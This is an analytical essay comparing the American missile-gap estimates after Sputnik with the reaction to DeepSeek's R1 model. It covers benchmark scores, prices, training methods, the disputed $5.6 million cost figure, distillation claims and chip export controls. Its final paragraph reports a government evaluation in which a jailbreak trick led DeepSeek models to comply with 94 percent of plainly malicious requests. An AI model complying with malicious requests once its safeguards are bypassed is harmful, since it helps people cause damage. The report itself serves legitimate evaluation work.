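Because a rocket's final speed depends on the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final mass, a little more speed greatly reduces the mass it can carry. The R-7's exhaust left the engines at roughly 3,000 metres per second, so if the rocket has to reach only 7,200 metres per second instead of 8,000, it can be about 30 percent heavier when its engines stop. On 4 October the R-7 put about seven and a half tonnes into orbit, nearly all of it the rocket's own empty core. By this rough calculation, the rocket could have carried an extra 30 percent of that mass, or more than two tonnes, as a warhead on a missile flight, even though the satellite it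 launched weighed only about as much as a man.

American analysts did not know the R-7's dimensions, so they worked from the engines they believed the Soviets had. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in December 1957, they calculated that the smallest rocket able to put Sputnik 1 into orbit could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles (about 7,000 to 8,300 kilometres). A rocket able to put the much heavier Sputnik 2 into orbit could carry the same warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles.

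They were right about the principle but underestimated the rocket. Its warhead weighed about 6,000 pounds, according to Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history of the episode appears in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection edited by Bird and Bird.

Sputnik was also easier to verify than the missile test of August 1957. In the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), finished sixteen days before Sputnik, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably flown two ICBMs. But they knew little about either flight beyond what Moscow had announced, and the test range was too short to prove that the missile could reach most of the United States. Anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit, which takes more speed than any missile flight. Moscow could still have exaggerated the satellites' weights, which,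 as the Army's intelligence chief pointed out, came only from Soviet announcements.

### What the launch did not show

Unlike a satellite, a warhead has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere at several kilometres per second. The dummy warhead on the August test flight had broken up during its descent. The CIA estimate contained no information on which kind of heat protection the Soviets were developing, but the analysts assumed from American experience that the problem would not delay them much.

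A missile must also be far more accurate than a satellite. At a range of 10,200 kilometres, an error of one metre per second when the engines stop moves the point of impact by about six kilometres. The same error would have changed the highest point of Sputnik 1's orbit by about four kilometres, which would not have mattered. That point was some 500 kilometres lower than Korolev's team had planned, and the launch was still a triumph. The agencies assumed that the Soviets wanted half their warheads to land within five nautical miles of the target, and warned that reaching orbit did not prove they could do this. They still expected the Soviets to succeed, because the shorter-range Soviet missiles were already accurate.

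The launch also did not reveal how quickly a crew could fire an R-7 in a crisis. The rocket burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled for long. By 1961 the agencies had a good idea of the practical difficulties. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) described a missile that might be twice as bulky as the American Atlas ICBM and probably travelled long distances only by rail. Each missile had to be assembled at its launch site and needed enough stored propellant to fill at least five large railway tank cars. These constraints were tolerable for a satellite launch, because engineers could choose the day, but they were a serious defect in a weapon that might have to be launched before enemy bombers arrived.

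One successful rocket is almost no evidence of how many others exist. Until 1960, every Soviet ICBM test and space launch used a single pad at Tyuratam. In December 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce ICBMs in quantity or building sites to fire them from. They reasoned instead that the Soviet Union had the factories, that its leaders badly wanted the weapon, and that there had been "ample time" to finish some sites.

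The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence was more cautious. He argued in a footnote that the August and September flights had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that testing of a specific ICBM had not yet begun. He was wrong about those flights, but he had noticed that American intelligence had detected only four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had put satellites into orbit.

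### Where the figure of 500 came from

Before the autumn of 1957, the agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), dated 12 November, moved the date to 1959 and put the number of missiles at about ten. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing of 11 December, gives a date between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

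The jump from ten missiles to hundreds came in the CIA estimate of that December. The agencies defined a "substantial" capability as 500 ICBMs with trained crews at finished sites, a definition they called arbitrary. They considered basing the missiles on 50 trains, each with ten missiles and more than a hundred railway cars, or at 50 fixed sites, some of them underground. They estimated that production would peak at 40 missiles a month and that the force would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, which they decided the Soviet economy could support. They concluded that the Soviet Union could have the 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

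This was a study of what Soviet industry could do, and the agencies admitted that they had no evidence of a plan to build this particular force. In August 1958, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* repeated the figure of 500 missiles but changed the date to 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. A footnote warned that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". But in the same paragraph the agencies wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable ICBM force as early as practicable. A reader who combined this intention with the figure would naturally have expected 500 missiles.

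The journalist Fred Kaplan gives a different origin for the number in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a chapter of which Bird and Bird reprint. American analysts had earlier predicted a Soviet fleet of about 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists cast doubt on this by studying photographs of the bombers' tail numbers, which ended only in the digits 0 to 4. The factory was evidently building the aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force believed. According to Kaplan, Sputnik then allowed Air Force intelligence to replace the 500 bombers with 500 missiles, a forecast that first appeared in the estimate of 12 November.

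The documents don't support the details of Kaplan's account. The missile section of the CIA's November estimate gives a figure of ten ICBMs, and the agencies were still forecasting 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960. Kaplan took his account of that estimate from a 1963 memorandum, and his dates for the 500 missiles, the end of 1961 or 1962, fit the August 1958 estimate better. The bomber forecast may still have made 500 seem a natural number to choose. Kaplan's main complaint, that there was no solid evidence for the 500 figure, is correct, and the agencies had acknowledged this at the time.

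### How the estimates fell

The earliest sign of trouble was that the agencies detected fewer test flights than they expected. In December 1957 they thought the Soviets would need 20 to 50 flights to perfect the missile and might reach three or four a month. By August 1958 the agencies had detected at most six flights over the full length of the test range.

That month Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of Eisenhower's defence policy, brought Colonel Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles. Lanphier worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas, and had heard that the Soviets were testing far more ICBMs than the CIA reported. Dulles had the claim investigated, but the CIA's count remained at six tests. According to Kaplan, this made no sense to Lanphier, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable enough for service. After only six tests, the Soviets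 could hardly be a year or two from having the forecast 100 missiles. Lanphier was right that the two figures conflicted, but he doubted the count of tests when the forecast was wrong.

The CIA took more than a year to reach that conclusion. In August 1959 Dulles consulted the Hyland Panel, a group of missile experts that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by then but learned that there had been 25. It decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be operational by late 1962.

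In February 1960 the agencies issued the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which tried to forecast what the Soviets would actually build. The agencies had little evidence about production, so they reasoned partly from American targets. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very good chance of severely damaging the American bomber bases. Only a crash programme could produce so many in time, and they saw no sign of one. They forecast 140 to 200 launchers, which they thought would be enough to deter the United States or to strike first if war seemed imminent.

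The table lists the main estimates. The early figures are for missiles that the Soviets could have, while most of the later ones are for launchers with missiles on them, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The figures from August 1960 onwards come from Bird and Bird.

| Estimate | What the figure counts | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | ICBMs ready for use in 1959 | about 10 | – | – |
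| December 1957 | ICBMs possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 500 | – | – |
| August 1958 | ICBMs possible in 1961 or 1962 | 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | Launchers expected in mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | ICBMs expected in mid-1961 | none agreed | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | Launchers in mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | Launchers at that date | 10–25 | – | – |
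| Later count | Launchers in mid-1961 | 4 | – | – |

In February 1960 the services' forecasts of Soviet missile strength were fairly close for 1961 but much further apart for later years. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected 640 launchers by mid-1963, against 350 to 450 in the main estimate. He believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. Kaplan says the Army and Navy predicted 50 missiles for mid-1961 in the February estimate, but their figure then was still close to 140. They lowered it to 50 in August, in an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes.

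Each service's figures suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more Air Force bombers and missiles, and a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. Kaplan reports that this was partly why the CIA and the Air Force discounted the Army and Navy's low figures. They also distrusted naval intelligence, whose head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The low figures were by far the closest, though even 50 was more than ten times too many. All the services had seen the same evidence, which was too thin to settle the argument.

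### Stoertz's explanation

Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, explained the error in a November 1968 paper that survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote it for the CIA's director to use with the incoming administration, and he had worked for the office that drafted the estimates, so he had some reason to be gentle. But he wrote that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. In their defence, he argued that they had lacked evidence, and that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it.

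Stoertz wrote that the analysts had decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was reasonable at first, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and could easily have missed a launch site. By 1960 the argument was weaker. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, judged that a large ICBM programme would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. Such an effort should have left traces in places that the planes had never photographed. Parkinson and Potter say that patchy photography could explain the missing launch sites, but not the absence of these other signs.

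Stoertz also blamed the assumption of a large and steady build-up. The analysts knew that the Soviets could build ICBMs and thought they would value them highly, so they projected an increase from the first few missiles to several hundred. They later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for better missiles. The flight tests gave no sign of that choice. About 80 percent of the missiles performed properly once launched, which made the R-7 look ready for wide use. But the tests mostly showed how well it flew, and little about how awkward it was to use as a weapon.

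The agencies had come close to seeing the difficulty in 1958. In the CIA estimate that August, they noted some evidence that the missile could carry 5,000 pounds instead of 2,000, but they preferred the lower figure because a missile big enough for the heavier load would be so hard to move and operate. They assumed that the Soviets would have designed a missile that was practical to deploy. If they had accepted the evidence for the bigger rocket, they would have had a reason to expect fewer missiles.

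The demand for numbers made matters worse. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 note for the CIA's director that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his analysts would have preferred to give no figures. But because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, he wrote, "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers." Military planners needed a figure, and once an estimate contained one, people could compare it with the number of missiles the United States planned to build.

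Stoertz mentions Khrushchev's boasts as part of the atmosphere, and they also seem to have influenced the analysts directly. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. According to Parkinson and Potter, the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. Many Americans had doubted the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957, which was broadly true, but Sputnik made later Soviet announcements more believable at a time when they were becoming less reliable.

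### The correction of 1961

American intelligence eventually got its answer from Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958. Its satellites photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. The first full success came in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but ICBM sites were large, and because the R-7 depended on railways, analysts knew to look along them.

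In the spring of 1960 a committee had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had kept to itself. It could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range, and rated four others as possible. Some officers in the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, believed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. As Corona's coverage grew, analysts could cross off suspected sites that had nothing to do with ICBMs or were in an early stage of construction. Photographs taken in June and July 1961 also revealed two new ICBM complexes.

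Meanwhile, analysts were learning why the R-7 was so scarce. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet rocket forces. Moscow said Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the CIA worked out what had happened over the following months. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a smaller ICBM with propellants that could stay in its tanks. The Soviets had little reason to build many R-7s if a more practical missile was coming.

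Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, spied for the CIA and the British. In a report the CIA issued on 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev's great ICBM programme hardly existed, though he warned that the Soviets would have many missiles in time. He handed over thousands of pages of documents, including a secret rocket forces bulletin from which analysts learned how Soviet missile units worked. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough, but it carried weight because it agreed with the photographs and the missile tests.

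Even then, the agencies were slow to lower their estimate. In June 1961, three weeks after Penkovsky's report, they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In an annex to that estimate, the CIA described the R-7's drawbacks in detail but also calculated that one large factory could have built 200 to 300 missiles by the middle of the year. The Hyland panel met again in early September and found no more than 25 working launch pads. On 21 September the agencies accepted a figure of 10 to 25 and expected little growth in the coming months. The Air Force again dissented, predicting that the Soviets would deploy more R-7s while they waited for the new missiles.

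The correction took nearly four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, largely because analysts needed pictures of nearly everywhere a launch site could be to show that the Soviets had deployed almost no ICBMs. U-2s could not provide that coverage, and Eisenhower also stopped their flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control.

The analysts' habits added to the delay. Stoertz says that after 1957 they meant to adjust their estimates gradually, so they based each new figure on the last one instead of on the evidence. Lowering the figure also invited suspicion. When Dulles explained the new estimate to two Senate committees in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

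The argument might have ended sooner if a U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 had succeeded. The Soviets shot down the plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, who was due to photograph Plesetsk, where they were deploying the R-7, and Yur'ya, where they were preparing a site for its successor. According to Parkinson and Potter, pictures of Yur'ya and of a new launch area at Tyuratam could have revealed the second generation of missiles and so undermined the assumption that the Soviets would deploy the R-7 widely. The United States sent no more U-2s over the Soviet Union after the shootdown.

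## What did R1 show about Chinese AI, and what was misjudged?

R1 showed that a Chinese company could match OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming four months after o1's first preview, and charge about one twenty-seventh of the price. It did not show that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million, that American chip export controls had failed, or that China had caught up in AI. Unlike the R-7, the model was open to inspection, so outsiders could check many of DeepSeek's claims within days, though not how many chips the company had or how much it had spent in total.

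### Scores and prices

DeepSeek's paper on R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the model with the December 2024 version of o1. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1 got 79.8 percent right and o1 79.2 percent. R1 also led 97.3 to 96.4 on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. o1 led 75.7 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its lead was much larger on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, at 47.0 to 30.1.

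Some of these gaps mean very little. The AIME set has only thirty problems, so R1's lead there was worth about a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had trouble using o1 from mainland China. They also warned that reworded versions of older test questions might have slipped into their training data. The research group Epoch AI counted eleven results that DeepSeek gave for both models, of which o1 won six. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) says o1 was probably slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the tests that suit their own models. By 24 January, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's user voting, after adjustment for style.

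However, OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a much stronger reasoning model than o1, as *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) pointed out for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. The paper added that Google had released a lower-priced reasoning model a month before R1, and that it beat R1 on the three tests for which Google had published scores. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed Google's model. Three tests are not many, but R1 was evidently not the only cheap reasoning model on sale.

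DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60, about 27 times as much for each. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, concludes that price set R1 apart more than ability did.

But a price includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large margin and DeepSeek's very small one, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. So the prices were poor evidence that R1 needed only one twenty-seventh as much computing. The low price was still a problem for OpenAI, because anyone could run R1 on rented chips, which would have kept DeepSeek from raising its price far above the cost of renting them.

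### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. DeepSeek first used this base model to build R1-Zero, an experiment to test whether a model could learn to reason without examples of human reasoning.

The researchers gave R1-Zero problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training method then compared each answer with the other 15:

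advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems some of the time, which is why R1 depended so heavily on V3.

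R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 rounds of training. Its answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start, usually when going back over its own work. The researchers called one such passage an "aha moment". Part of the improvement came after about 8,200 rounds, when they doubled the maximum length of an answer. This probably explains why the first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave a lower final score of 71.0 percent.

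R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, which people and other DeepSeek models had adapted from R1-Zero's output. It added more reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked solutions, and trained the base model again on these and 200,000 other samples. A last round of reinforcement learning followed. The later stages mainly turned the model into a product people would want to use. They did little for its mathematics, since R1 finished less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME.

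Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, considered R1-Zero more important than R1 because it had learned to reason without human feedback. He also thought R1 disproved the idea that OpenAI had a secret ingredient nobody else could reproduce.

### The $5.6 million

The famous cost figure belongs to V3 and not to R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final stage. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800:

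2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

This much computing takes about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The resulting $5.6 million is a final-run cost, the price of the computing used in the last successful training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek disclosed in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing the method that DeepSeek used to compress its models' running store of text, and the $5.6 million does not include that work.

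The figure also seems to leave out an earlier reasoning model. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling a model from the R1 series into it. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's final training stage can hardly cover training that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

DeepSeek at first published no cost for R1. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues reported 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Adding V3's cost brings the computing cost for both models to about $5.9 million. The researchers had also tested their methods on a smaller model with older chips, and the paper's table does not appear to include that work.

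Many people thought the V3 figure was too low to be true. Epoch AI tested it with a standard rule, that training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek said that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H800 could do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ of these calculations a second. To finish the main training in the hours DeepSeek reported, its chips needed to run at only 23 percent of that speed. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported.

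These checks make the claim plausible but don't prove it, because both rely on DeepSeek's own description of its training. No outsider could verify the number of tokens, and if DeepSeek had used twice as many, it would have needed roughly twice the computing. Estimates made without such details can be very inaccurate. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. The gap arose partly because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote in each round, and assumed 65,536 when the real number was 512.

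DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain. Patel and colleagues believed that the company and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. They put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. If they were right about the number of chips, V3's final run used about 4 percent of them, but High-Flyer also used the chips for trading. Alexandr Wang, the head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, a more powerful Hopper chip. Stratechery guessed that Wang had misremembered a post by Patel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same mistake in interviews and later corrected it, citing SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips. All three claims may rest on one estimate, so the frequent repetition of the number 50,000 is weak evidence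 for it.

Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing power it used for R1 because the number would reveal how many chips it had. DeepSeek's later figures do not support this. It reported training R1 on 512 chips, a quarter of the number it had already disclosed for V3.

The most damaging mistake in January was to compare the cost of V3's final training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything. It should be compared with the cost of other final runs. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Even these estimates depend on how costs are counted. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At DeepSeek's $2 an hour, that would be about $61 million, roughly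 a third of Stanford's estimate. Llama therefore cost somewhere between 11 and 30 times as much as V3, which is an impressive difference but far smaller than the factor of several hundred that people got by comparing $6 million with billions.

### Was V3 on trend?

The most influential challenge to the cost claim was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1 came out. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend chip export controls, which he had publicly asked the government to strengthen a few weeks earlier. He therefore had strong reasons to play down V3, but unlike most other commentators, he also knew what a comparable American model had cost.

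Amodei argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, as developers find better designs and chips improve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to twelve months before DeepSeek trained V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was not as good, so he halved the expected cost again. By that estimate, V3 would have been "on trend" at an eighth of the cost of the American models. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal less cost.

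Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted, as Amodei implied. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this, because he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. The fourfold yearly rate was his guess. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone improved efficiency about 1.7 times a year. Over seven to ten months, a fourfold yearly rate lowers costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $35 million. Amodei's conclusion could be wrong by a factor of about two. His larger point, that V3 was not hundreds of times cheaper than its American equivalents, holds for any reasonable choice of numbers.

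Patel and colleagues, who sell research rather than models, also estimated the improvement at about fourfold a year. They gave DeepSeek more credit than Amodei did for reaching this combination of cost and ability first.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, accuses Amodei of chauvinism. It objects that he praised the coding of the October 2024 version of Sonnet but used an older version to estimate DeepSeek's lag. DeepSeek's own tests compared V3 with the October version. V3 solved fewer of the real software faults in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, 42.0 percent against Sonnet's 50.8, but scored 39.2 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against Sonnet's 16.0. On these figures, V3 was behind in coding but well ahead in mathematics compared with a model only two months older, a difference that a single lag in months does not show.

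Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he thought essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small amount of money still bought large gains, and for a while several companies could catch up. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had been very cheap, and a later figure of $294,000 confirmed this. But he did not mention R1-Zero, which Thompson and others found the most original part of the work. He did concede that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, which had never happened before, and he called this geopolitically significant.

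### What the published weights revealed

Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, Epoch AI could check the model's size from a file released with them. Nearly all the parameters are in the model's specialist parts, called experts. Multiplying out the experts' dimensions gives 653 billion parameters, which is consistent with DeepSeek's total of 671 billion. Outsiders could also repeat the tests and measure how much computing the model used. None of this was possible with o1, because OpenAI had kept its weights private.

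The weights do not show how many tokens DeepSeek trained on, how many runs failed, or what other models it was working on. DeepSeek did not publish its training data either, and the size of its chip stock was still in dispute long afterwards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the country's AI chips from outside, expresses the hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* had to rely on a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's remarks to judge what DeepSeek could do with its computing resources. After Sputnik, American analysts had similarly been unable to count Soviet missiles, even though they could track the satellite.

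Outsiders also could not tell from the weights whether DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI told reporters that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish its evidence. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, also without showing how they knew. Stratechery admitted it had no proof but thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not distilled, because the practice was probably widespread. American companies forbid distillation in their terms of service but find it hard to prevent.

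In the revised R1 paper, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that the V3 base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They said some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. They denied deliberately including such text in the last phase of the base model's training. The denial is narrow, and outsiders cannot test it without the data.

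Distillation is a better explanation for V3 than for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them. R1-Zero improved because a program marked its answers right or wrong, and that procedure needs no other model. DeepSeek may have had help building the model it started from, but if the published account is accurate, it raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without such help.

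### Had frontier AI become cheap?

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips. Amodei predicted the opposite, arguing that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the saving on a better model because it is worth so much to them. Events over the next year and a half supported his prediction. According to Taboga, the use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply after R1, but the use of closed models also grew and demand for AI chips did not fall.

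DeepSeek's price advantage shrank too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, which is more useful than the price per token because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer.

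DeepSeek regained some ground on cost with V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April 2026. Only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, was close enough in ability and price for a fair comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This is a modest advantage compared with R1's 27-fold advantage in list price. DeepSeek had also raised its prices, to $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens.

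So an older level of ability had become cheap, as in earlier years, while the best models remained expensive to build. Another Chinese company released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at prices close to those of the leading American models.

### Had the chip controls failed?

DeepSeek acquired its H800s after the first chip controls and before the tighter ones of October 2023. It is unclear whether the company also had banned chips. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 10,000 H100s, which the controls had covered from the beginning. Amodei reasoned that any H100s must have been smuggled, but noted that Nvidia had described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant. Stratechery said DeepSeek had probably used only legal chips.

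The two commentators disagreed more sharply about how the controls had affected DeepSeek's engineering. Amodei wrote that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations, since the company had plenty of chips. Thompson pointed to the design of V3. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic and programmed them in a difficult low-level language. Thompson argued that nobody would do this with H100s. He is more convincing about the communication software. But V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which saves computing on any chip, so the controls explain only part of its efficiency.

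If the chip export controls were supposed to stop any Chinese company from approaching the frontier, R1 showed that they had not worked. Amodei thought they were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips that the most advanced AI would need. A few tens of thousands would always get through, he wrote, but purchases worth tens of billions of dollars are hard to hide.

China was still short of computing power almost two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the centre had the computing power of 81,000 H100s and would reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, a small fraction of the millions of chips Amodei had in mind.

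Huawei cannot easily catch up with Nvidia. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had access to 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. It expected this gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grew, but it also expected Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from almost three times to nine. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would be roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls, calculates that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output.

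These figures show that Chinese developers were short of chips, but they don't show how much of the shortage the controls had caused. Some of it comes from weaknesses in China's own industry. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. That preference also suggests that the controls hurt, since without them Chinese companies would presumably buy many more Nvidia chips.

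### Had China drawn level?

In January 2025 Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories. Amodei put the gap at seven to ten months. Both estimates contradict the idea that China had caught up and the belief, common in 2024, that it was two or three years behind.

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, covered R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of the 19 benchmarks and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and computer security. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

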